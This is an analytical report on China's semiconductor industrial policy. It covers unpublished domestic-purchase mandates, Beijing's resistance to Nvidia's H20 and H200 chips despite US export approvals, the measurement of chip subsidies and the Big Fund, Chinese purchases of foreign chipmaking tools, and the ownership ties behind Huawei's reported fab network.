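Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers face a similar rule for machines. To get approval to build or expand a plant, they must show through their tenders that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese suppliers do not yet make everything a factory needs. These lines use the machines that US controls restrict most tightly, so the mandate is weakest there.

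| Reported instruction | Who gave it | Who must comply | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace foreign chips in telecom networks by 2027 | MIIT | State-owned operators | No |
| Use only domestic AI chips | Authorities that the sources did not name | Data centres with state funding | No |
| Buy more than half of chips from domestic suppliers | Shanghai and other local governments | State-owned data centres | Yes, in Shanghai |
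| Buy at least half of equipment from Chinese makers | Authorities that approve new plants | Chipmakers adding capacity | No |
| Avoid Nvidia's H20 and later its H200 | Several regulators | Internet and AI companies | No |

Without the texts of the orders, basic facts remain in doubt, including which chips the telecom order covers. CSIS says it covers all foreign semiconductors in the networks, whereas the Journal described it as covering the core processors. Replacing every chip would take far more work. Even an accurate leak shows only what an official said in a meeting, and a company may still comply slowly or win an exemption.

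Unpublished instructions probably suit Beijing because officials can relax them without publicly backing down, and foreign governments will find them harder to challenge under trade rules. Researchers who rely on the published plans will therefore miss some of the most important parts of the policy.

### The H20

Nvidia's sales to China show how quickly such instructions can change a market. After BIS tightened export limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with fast memory but much less processing power than its main products.

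In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It said in July that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to 26 October 2025.

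China gave up relatively little by refusing the H20, because domestic chips were getting close to matching it. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E processors, which CSIS says are comparable to the H20, based on the claims made about them. The H200 is much more powerful, scoring nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the BIS performance measure.

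### Washington approves the H200 and Beijing blocks it

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 and announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the US government collects its share as a tariff on that import.

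The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this decision in the January 2026 rule. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS predicted that case-by-case review would bring only about 100 more licence applications a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips also keep writing software for them.

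Beijing had begun to resist H200 purchases before BIS posted its rule on 13 January, the date given by Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. On 8 January, Nusca (2026) relayed reports in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* that technology firms had been told to pause their orders. On 13 January, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted sources say*. Customs authorities told their agents that week that the chip could not enter the country. One person briefed on the matter called it "basically a ban for now".

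The two governments' conditions also conflicted, so a chip purchase that met one government's terms would fail the other's. The American rule offered case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. According to Jordamøn, Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations.

Hong Kong offered a partial way around this conflict, because BIS treats it as part of China but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. That may be why so many H200s ended up there.

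In May 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the H200 had still brought in no revenue from China. Beijing's position softened in July, when officials told Alibaba, DeepSeek and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that they could buy limited numbers of the chips if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. Asked about chip exports, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said that China's position had been consistent and that it favoured cooperation, without mentioning the purchase limits.

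H200 deliveries started slowly. In mid-July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Kessler's testimony to Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. By mid-August, ByteDance and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But most of the chips that each company had a US licence to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

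In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that Nvidia had since stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### How many chips arrived

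Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS approved their licences.

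People who spoke to Reuters described a large stock of H200s in Hong Kong and much smaller deliveries to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Measure | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies asked to send to China | 3.4 million | Inquisitr |
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD | Inquisitr |
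| Stock waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | AsiaOne |
| Possible total of Chinese import approvals, as of July | Under 200,000 H200s | The Straits Times |
| Deliveries to several large internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each | AsiaOne |

If "several" means five, those companies received about 50,000 chips, or less than 6 percent of what BIS had approved. Estimates of China's computing power based on American approvals would therefore have been badly wrong.

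The stockpile figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own much of the stock, or the two anonymous sources may have overestimated it.

In early December 2026, American law still allowed H200 sales with a licence, but Nvidia was not shipping any, and Beijing had not approved large imports. Hong Kong may not be able to use the chips either, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city cannot power them. At their maximum of 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

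Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that the US government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

### Obsolete leverage or a self-imposed shortage

Threatening to withhold a chip gives Washington leverage only if Chinese companies depend on it, so Beijing's refusal of the H200 could make a later ban harmless. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took roughly this view, and Roy cites his remark that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. The US government had also restricted and then reopened sales of the H20 within a few months, which gave Chinese planners a good reason not to rely on its permission.

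Sales figures seem to support this reading, though market share is a poor measure here. CSIS cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and reports that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. But if Beijing keeps foreign chips out, the domestic share rises even if Chinese factories don't make any more chips.

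Beijing may instead be denying its own companies the computing power that the US controls were meant to deny them. According to Jordamøn, Huawei aimed to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips by the end of 2026. Huawei lists the chip's peak speed as 1,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, compared with about 1,980 trillion for Nvidia's H200. At those speeds, 600,000 H200s would match roughly 1.2 million of Huawei's chips, more than 1.5 times its target. Real performance also depends on memory and software, where Nvidia is stronger. Even if the true stock in Hong Kong were only 300,000 H200s, Beijing would be keeping out a great deal of computing power.

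Prices and orders also suggest that domestic chips do not meet Chinese companies' needs. One of AsiaOne's sources said that by the end of October a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A worldwide shortage of memory chips may account for part of the increase. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the US rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

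Beijing's July decision suggests that officials know about the shortage. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap in the near term. Analysts in the same article described the limited approvals as a way to ease the bottleneck in training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Officials reportedly wanted companies to save H200s for training and use domestic processors for inference (running finished models). Chinese analysts cited by Tao say domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks, but the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time.

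The evidence for a self-imposed shortage is stronger for 2026. Beijing appears to be accepting the shortage in the hope of ending American leverage later, and whether it succeeds will depend on how many good chips Chinese foundries can make. Its motives are uncertain, and it may also have held back imports to gain concessions in trade talks.

The shortage also affects enforcement. Some of AsiaOne's sources said small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. An approved buyer that brings in its licensed chips this way may be breaking only China's import restrictions, but an intermediary that sells them to someone the licence does not name may also be breaking American law. Beijing's limits have raised the price that intermediary can charge.

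## Subsidy accounts and what the money bought

Purchasing mandates make customers pay part of the cost of China's chip programme. The state covers much of the rest through ministries, banks, city governments and investment funds. Analysts disagree widely on the total, mainly because they count different kinds of support. What the recipients bought matters more for the export controls than how much they received. A chipmaker that spends state money on Dutch lithography machines can weaken the controls for years, whereas money spent on an abandoned factory barely affects them.

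### How analysts count support

Grants are the easiest support to count, because companies usually report them as income. Analysts estimate tax relief by comparing the tax a company paid with what it would have owed at the standard rate. The subsidy in cheap land is the market price minus the price the company paid, but a market price is hard to find where the government controls the supply. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinese local governments typically provide land and utilities to chip factories below cost. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, produced the study.

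The subsidy in a cheap loan is the interest the borrower doesn't pay. Suppose a state bank lends a memory maker $2 billion for ten years at 3 percent, when a commercial bank would have charged such a risky company 6.5 percent. The company saves 3.5 percent of $2 billion, or $70 million, every year. Discounted at 6.5 percent, ten years of savings are worth about $500 million today, so the loan helps the company about as much as a $500 million grant would, even though its accounts show only the interest it paid.

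The 6.5 percent rate is the weak point in this calculation because the commercial loan never happened. The yearly subsidy would be $40 million at a commercial rate of 5 percent and $100 million at 8 percent. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by that much on the rate for a company with no credit history outside China.

The subsidy in an equity purchase is even harder to measure. If the state buys $2 billion of new shares and earns 4 percent a year where private investors would have demanded 12, it gives up $160 million a year. But nobody knows the return until the state sells, and sometimes the return is good. According to Yicai Global's *China Chip Stock Investors Cash Out Nearly USD1 Billion in June*, the first phase of the Big Fund raised 2.6 billion yuan ($384 million) in May and June 2026 by selling 3 percent of National Silicon Industry, a wafer supplier. Counting the original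 purchase as a grant would have overstated the subsidy.

Leaving equity out is probably a bigger mistake. In *China's SME Industrial Policy*, Ebrahimi compiled the state support received by 22 Chinese companies, mostly makers of chipmaking equipment.

| Year | Share purchases by the state and state-owned companies | Grants and tax credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.26 billion | $0.87 billion |
| 2022 | $0.89 billion | $0.28 billion |
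| 2023 | $1.78 billion | $0.50 billion |

Share purchases made up more than three quarters of the money in every year. Many of the companies publish no accounts, so Ebrahimi estimated their grants and tax credits from the ratios at listed companies. The figures are therefore more reliable for the group than for any single firm.

### Support as a share of revenue

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has made the broadest international comparison. The OECD (2026) used company accounts to estimate the grants, tax relief and cheap loans that 525 large industrial firms received between 2005 and 2024. Using company accounts rather than government budgets allowed it to include support from cities and provinces.

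This support averaged just over 2 percent of revenue for chip companies worldwide. For Chinese chip companies, it reached nearly 10 percent in 2021 and 2022, according to the OECD. The 10 percent figure covers only those two years, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to every year. The ratio also depends on sales. In 2024, subsidies to chip companies worldwide rose, but their sales grew by 30 percent, so the ratio fell slightly.

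Averages also hide large differences between firms. OECD's *How governments back the largest manufacturing firms* (2025) found that subsidies exceeded 15 percent of revenue in some cases, mostly at Chinese companies. The semiconductor industry was among those where subsidies this large were most common.

The OECD's database doesn't yet include state equity, although its economists are working to add it. *Measuring distortions in international markets*, an earlier OECD study of 21 large chip firms, did include it and found more than $50 billion of government support between 2014 and 2018. Support through cheap debt and equity was especially large and concentrated in one jurisdiction. Chinese toolmakers rely heavily on state equity, so the 10 percent figure probably understates total support in those two years.

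The OECD also estimates that subsidies explain 59 percent of Chinese firms' gains in world market share between 2005 and 2023. It first estimates statistically how much market share a firm gains for each extra percentage point of subsidy. Suppose the gain is 0.02 points of market share, and a firm's subsidy rate is 5 points above its industry's average. The firm's predicted gain is 0.10 points. If it actually gained 0.17 points, subsidies explain 59 percent of the gain.

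This estimate covers Chinese firms in 15 industries, including steel, ships and solar panels, so it cannot show how much of a chipmaker's growth came from subsidies. The OECD found no significant gain in productivity. Causal studies can test that finding better than subsidy accounts can.

China's commerce ministry rejected the findings, according to South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*. It said that the OECD's definition of a subsidy departed from the consensus at the World Trade Organization, and that the OECD credited market gains "solely" to government money. The second objection is wrong, because the OECD's figure of 59 percent leaves 41 percent for other causes. The ministry's objection to the definition is more reasonable, since estimates of below-market loans depend on an assumed commercial interest rate.

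Zhu He and Guo Kai, economists at the China Finance 40 Forum, argue that growth now depends more on cash flow, equity and profits than on cheap credit, according to Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. This could be true of the chip industry even if state support stays high, because the state supplies much of the equity.

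The OECD reports that many Chinese companies used to list their grants one by one but now publish a single total under "other income". This may make future subsidy estimates less accurate.

### Does China spend 3.6 times as much as the United States?

A widely repeated comparison puts Chinese chip subsidies at 3.6 times the American level. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* divides $142 billion for China by $39 billion for the United States to get this ratio. Both figures are in a chart that *The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS study by Kennedy (2026), reprints from Varadarajan and colleagues.

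The $142 billion is the capital of Chinese investment funds, including money they had not yet spent. Varadarajan and colleagues give about $20 billion, $32 billion and $40 billion for the Big Fund's three phases and some $50 billion for local funds. These figures add up to $142 billion only if the third phase is included, although Tom's Hardware writes that the total leaves it out. Kennedy's chart dates the spending to 2014–2023, before the third phase had started investing. Without that phase, the total is $102 billion and the ratio falls to 2.6.

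The American $39 billion consists of manufacturing grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and leaves out a 25 percent tax credit for building chip factories. By May 2024, companies had announced more than $350 billion of investment in the American chip industry. If they made all of that investment and it all qualified, the credit would be worth nearly $90 billion, bringing the ratio close to 1. Some of those projects will never be finished, and the Chinese total also omits grants, tax relief, and cheap loans and land. The ratio is too crude to show which government supports its industry more, or by how much.

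The round figure of about $150 billion is an even weaker measure of spending. Penny Pritzker, then US Commerce Secretary, described a $150 billion Chinese chip programme in November 2016, when most of that money would have been planned but not yet spent. The figure's closeness to $142 billion doesn't confirm either number.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Grants, tax relief and cheap loans to large Chinese chip firms | 2021 and 2022 | Nearly 10 percent of revenue |
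| Ebrahimi | State equity, grants and tax credits for Chinese toolmakers | 2021–2023 | $7.6 billion |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Capital of the Big Fund and local funds | From 2014, including planned capital | $142 billion |

Estimates for Chinese industry as a whole are just as sensitive to assumptions. CSIS's *Red Ink* put total industrial support in 2019 at about $250 billion, a deliberately low estimate. It lists items that would raise the figure, such as additional cheap credit, subsidies to unlisted private firms and unpaid bills at state-owned companies. The Wire China's *Big Spender* (2022) reports that Kennedy got $700 billion a year by changing the assumptions.

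### The Big Fund and the cities

The Big Fund raises money from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies, including the national tobacco monopoly, and buys shares in chip companies.

| Phase | Capital | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| I, from 2014 | 139 billion yuan ($20 billion) | 67 percent to manufacturing; 6 percent to equipment and materials |
| II, from 2019 | 201 billion yuan (about $30 billion) | Mostly manufacturing; 10 percent to equipment and materials by March 2022 |
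| III, from 2024 | $47.5 billion | Planned focus on equipment, manufacturing tools and AI processors |

The first phase put little money into chipmaking tools because Chinese factories could buy better ones abroad. The third phase targets the products that US controls restrict most. It has more capital, but toolmaking depends on accumulated engineering skill, which takes longer to build than a factory.

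Provinces and cities have set up at least 15 chip funds of their own since 2015, and they do not simply follow Beijing. Ebrahimi checked whether state-owned companies bought more shares in a toolmaker during the three months after the Big Fund invested, and found no consistent pattern. At AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, state-owned shareholders all moved in the same direction in only 4 of 11 such periods. Three months is a short window, and officials may coordinate in ways that share purchases don't show, but it is still hard to treat all this money as one centrally directed budget given this result.

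An analyst could easily count state money that never reached a chipmaker. In June 2026, for example, SMIC bought the 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary that it did not already own. The five sellers included the Big Fund, which became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout*). SMIC paid with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), so the deal gave it no cash.

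The price valued the subsidiary at about twice its book value, according to Caixin Global's *SMIC buys out chip unit for $5.8 billion in consolidation push* (2025). If anything, that favoured the state-backed sellers, though profitable factories often sell for more than book value. Any subsidy came years earlier, when these investors helped pay for the factory. SMIC also planned to bring in new state capital. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) describes the buyout and the new capital together as a way to ease short-term pressure on earnings while paying for long-term research.

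### Two memory makers and an unfinished factory

China launched three large memory companies in 2016, all with heavy local or national backing. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Kennedy reports that YMTC can stack more than 232 layers of memory cells, fairly close to Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT, in Hefei, has made similar progress in DRAM, the working memory used to build HBM. Both companies kept advancing after the United States restricted their access to equipment.

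Fujian Jinhua, the third company, also planned to make DRAM. BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018, before it began mass production. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled. YMTC had been running factories for years when BIS listed it in December 2022. Three companies are too few to prove a rule, but equipment controls seem to do much more damage to a chipmaker that is still installing its machines than to one already in production.

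State money has also gone to companies with little chance of success. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, announced a 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) plan for factories making chips at 14 nm and below. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and received an ASML lithography machine in December 2019. Within weeks the company had pledged it as collateral for a bank loan. The local government took over the company in 2020, and the staff lost their jobs in early 2021. They had not produced a commercial chip, but a tally of announced investment would have included the full 128 billion yuan.

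Some money was lost to corruption. In 2022 investigators detained Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and several people from the company that managed its investments. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Unigroup had defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and gone through bankruptcy restructuring. Though badly run, it was also the original parent of YMTC, one of the programme's clearest successes.

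The failures of some state-backed companies offer less reassurance about export controls than they seem to, because a government that backs three memory companies can lose one and still get a domestic supplier.

### Buying foreign tools while it is legal

Chinese chipmakers have used much of their money to buy equipment from the countries that are trying to restrict them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, draws on sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Customers in China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. This was 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue.

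State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of Chinese spending on foreign tools, or about $26 billion in a single year. That is more than half the entire capital of the Big Fund's third phase. The fund could not have paid for purchases on that scale by itself, so loans, local governments and the chipmakers' own revenue must have supplied much of the money.

China's equipment purchases are clearest in lithography. The table shows China's share of the machines ASML sold each year. Immersion machines, the more capable type of DUV equipment, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

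| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26 percent | 45 percent | 70 percent |
| Dry lithography | 36 percent | 52 percent | 64 percent |
| All lithography | 29 percent | 44 percent | 59 percent |

The Dutch government stopped exports of ASML's best immersion machines to China in late 2023. Chinese orders for the two newest models fell to zero, while orders for an older one, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled in 2024. The older machine can still make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently. American rules required a licence only for shipments to certain advanced factories, so other Chinese companies could buy the machine freely.

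The House Select Committee on the CCP did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, so better enforcement of the existing rules would have stopped few of these sales. The committee wants tighter rules and its report is written to argue for them, but the sales figures came from the toolmakers. The figures don't measure how many machines are in storage. Many must have gone straight into use, because Chinese factories were expanding production of older chips at the same time.

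A legal stockpile can still create an enforcement problem later. A chipmaker that buys a machine for older chips can move it to an advanced production line or pass it to a company on the Entity List. BIS would have to detect that transfer inside China, where it can rarely carry out inspections. The original purchase wouldn't alert BIS, because it was legal.

Listing individual buyers has moved some sales to other customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers cut their sales to companies already under US restrictions by 56 percent, to $786 million. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to restricted companies and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, most of which was not subject to US licensing. Lam's sales to customers already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to Chinese companies that Washington restricted later rose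 by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the new customers were substitutes for the old ones, but Lam may have found other buyers in a growing market.

BIS also licensed some of the purchases. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its listed affiliates, and BIS approved 110 of them. These licences were probably for older types of equipment.

Machines already in China still need spare parts and repairs, so foreign governments keep some influence over the stockpile. ASML asked BIS for licences covering two Chinese factories and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee examined. But most ASML parts and services come from the Netherlands and do not need American approval, so the Dutch government has more control over how long these machines keep running.

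### Paying for defects and spare suppliers

Subsidies can also keep a factory running when too many of its chips fail. Kennedy cites reports that SMIC's yield is 20 to 40 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. If processing a wafer costs $10,000 and each wafer holds 60 large chips, a factory with a 90 percent yield gets 54 working chips at $185 each, while one with a 30 percent yield gets 18 at $556 each. For a million working chips, the lower yield adds about $370 million to the cost.

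The state can afford that but, as in the learning-curve example, a limit on quantity is harder to overcome with money. The number of wafers rises from about 18,500 to 55,600, which takes three times as much machine time, so the factory must either buy more machines or improve the yield. Subsidies for low-yield production therefore help most when the chipmaker has already stockpiled foreign equipment.

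It is unclear how much of this cost the state bears. SMIC as a whole is profitable, with a net profit of $479 million on revenue of $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Profits on older chips could be covering losses on advanced ones, or customers with no access to TSMC could be paying enough to cover the cost of defective chips. Separate accounts for 7 nm production would settle the question, but SMIC doesn't publish them.

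CXMT is a clearer case of investors continuing to fund a company despite losses. In the prospectus for its Shanghai listing, it reported a loss for every year from 2022 to 2024. Investors that cared only about early profits might have closed it before it became a serious DRAM producer.

Public money also keeps competing toolmakers in business. SiCarrier, a state-owned company in Shenzhen with close links to Huawei, raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. It competes with older firms such as Naura and AMEC in several kinds of equipment. If BIS cuts off parts to one firm, the others can try to take over its customers. This duplication probably wastes a lot of money, but it makes the industry harder to stop through the Entity List.

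### What money has not bought

When the House committee reported in October 2025, China had not produced a commercially viable immersion DUV machine, let alone an EUV one. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. They are short of the precision optics that ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop business if Zeiss were unable to supply it for a long period. Part of China's difficulty is therefore finding or training suppliers two or three steps up the supply chain from the chip factory, where there may be only one good company in the world.

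Chinese chip companies also spend less of their revenue on research, 9.2 percent compared with 17.7 percent at American firms, according to Kennedy. American companies have 50.4 percent of world chip sales and Chinese companies have 4.5 percent, so if those research averages apply across both industries, American firms spend more than 20 times as much on research.

Part of the percentage gap comes from the kinds of companies in each country. American firms mostly design chips or make tools, which requires heavy research spending, while China has more foundries and packaging firms. TSMC spends only about 7 percent of its revenue on research and still leads the world in manufacturing, so 9.2 percent is not low for a foundry. Chinese state laboratories also do research that doesn't appear in company accounts, and Huawei spent $206 billion on research across all its businesses between 2010 and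 2024. The dollar gap is probably real and large, but comparing the percentages understates how much Chinese companies invest for the work they do.

More money might not close the gap quickly. The House committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use, and argues that stricter limits on foreign tools would therefore do little to speed their progress. The claim about capital is plausible for a small industry that lacks experienced engineers. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a wider ban would also give those toolmakers a protected market, as in Krugman's model. Chinese factories would then have more reason to run unproven domestic machines and report what goes wrong.

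## Company records and ownership ties

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so BIS has to know which companies are connected. That is hard in an industry where one city government can own several chipmakers, and where Huawei reportedly works with factories it does not formally own. Journalists, congressional staff and data firms have traced many of these ties through public records. These records are fairly good evidence of who owns a company but much weaker evidence of who directs it.

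### How researchers link companies

Chinese companies must register their shareholders, capital, address and legal representative (the person who can sign for the company). Researchers look up a firm's shareholders, then the owners of those shareholders, until they reach a person, a government body or an owner they can't trace. They also look for other companies with the same legal representative. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that SiCarrier's legal representative, Yu Hai, was also a legal representative, manager or director at four other firms. One of them, Yuliangsheng, builds lithography machines, and the others make chemicals, etching tools and optics.

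Other documents can reveal business ties between firms with different owners. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, studied the prospectus of MaxOne Semiconductor, which makes probe cards for testing chips. For three years running, more than a third of MaxOne's sales went to a chip designer that it called only "Company B". Kharon concluded that this was probably HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm. Huawei's investment fund Hubble had bought a stake in MaxOne in 2021, a senior Huawei employee joined its board a year later, and old MaxOne job advertisements named HiSilicon as a customer. MaxOne, Huawei and HiSilicon did not answer Kharon's questions.

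This is good evidence that HiSilicon was a customer and fairly good evidence that it was the largest one. It doesn't show that any American component reached Huawei through MaxOne. Kharon found six companies that had taken Huawei money and then hidden the name of their main customer when they went public. One of them, Triductor, had also removed some online references to Huawei, so this kind of research may get harder as companies learn what investigators look for.

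| Record | What it can suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder register | Two firms have the same owner | A city may own many companies that have nothing to do with each other |
| Directors and legal representatives | The same people run both firms | Investors often put one person on several boards |
| Prospectus | One customer dominates sales | Firms may hide a customer's name for ordinary commercial reasons |
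| Patents | Engineers or inventions have moved between firms | Suppliers and customers sometimes develop products together |
| Address | The firms share premises | Many companies register at the same agent's office |
| Job advertisement | The firm works for a particular customer | Recruiters exaggerate |

Similar company names can mislead even BIS. According to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), BIS had listed six aliases connected with the American distributor Arrow Electronics under an unrelated Hong Kong company, Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong). BIS removed the aliases in November 2025 and left the Hong Kong company on the list.

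### Huawei's reported network

The state asset agency of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, owns Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group. The House committee reports that this group owns four companies that work with Huawei. PXW makes processors, SwaySure makes memory, Pengxinxu runs another chip plant and SiCarrier makes chipmaking tools.

The evidence that these companies work for Huawei comes mostly from people in the industry and from visits to the sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Huawei was helping PXW and Pengxinxu build their plants and had acquired two other plants, from Fujian Jinhua and a company called Si'En. The House committee makes a weaker claim about Si'En, that Huawei had at least seriously discussed investing in it.

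The Financial Times later published satellite images of three new plants at Guanlan, near Huawei's headquarters. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, SiCarrier and SwaySure run two of them, and Huawei is linked to the third. The images confirm that the plants were built quickly after 2022, but not that Huawei directs all three. TrendForce, citing the same investigation, reports that SiCarrier began as part of a Huawei laboratory.

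Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, and denies running memory plants with SwaySure, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust*. None of these accounts shows Huawei holding shares in the four Shenzhen companies, so the denials could be true in a narrow legal sense even if Huawei works closely with all four. There are also fewer independent sources than reports, because congressional letters and industry newsletters cite the same news investigations.

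BIS listed PXW in December 2022, but the listing did not apply to other companies with the same owner. In October 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to list them too. Their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024) argued that SwaySure and Pengxinxu posed the same risk as PXW.

BIS listed SwaySure and Pengxinxu in December 2024, along with SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng and Si'En. In the two years between the listings, the sister companies could buy many foreign tools without a licence, although China-wide controls still covered a few dozen of the most advanced types. SwaySure and Pengxinxu were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

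*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than half of it with American companies. That would be nearly a fifth of what Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers that year. But the estimate depends on which factories count as Huawei's, which Huawei disputes.

Patel and colleagues also describe Pengjin, an unlisted company that was building a plant across the street from PXW. They say Pengjin makes gallium nitride chips, but the South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* says it makes chipmaking equipment. US officials considered listing Pengjin because they feared it was buying restricted equipment for Huawei, but it was not among the 140 organisations BIS added in December 2024.

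The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to work more slowly than the people who set up such companies. A committee of several government departments votes on each addition to the Entity List and needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US interests. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) lists SiCarrier and the others, citing a "significant risk" that they would help Huawei make advanced chips. BIS did not publish the underlying facts, so outsiders cannot check how strong they were.

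### Aishengna

In July 2026 Reuters reported that another company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (*China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, The Standard, 2026). No Chinese company had a commercially viable machine of this type when the House committee reported nine months earlier. Aishengna's version still needs testing and is far behind ASML's. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the manufacturer planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

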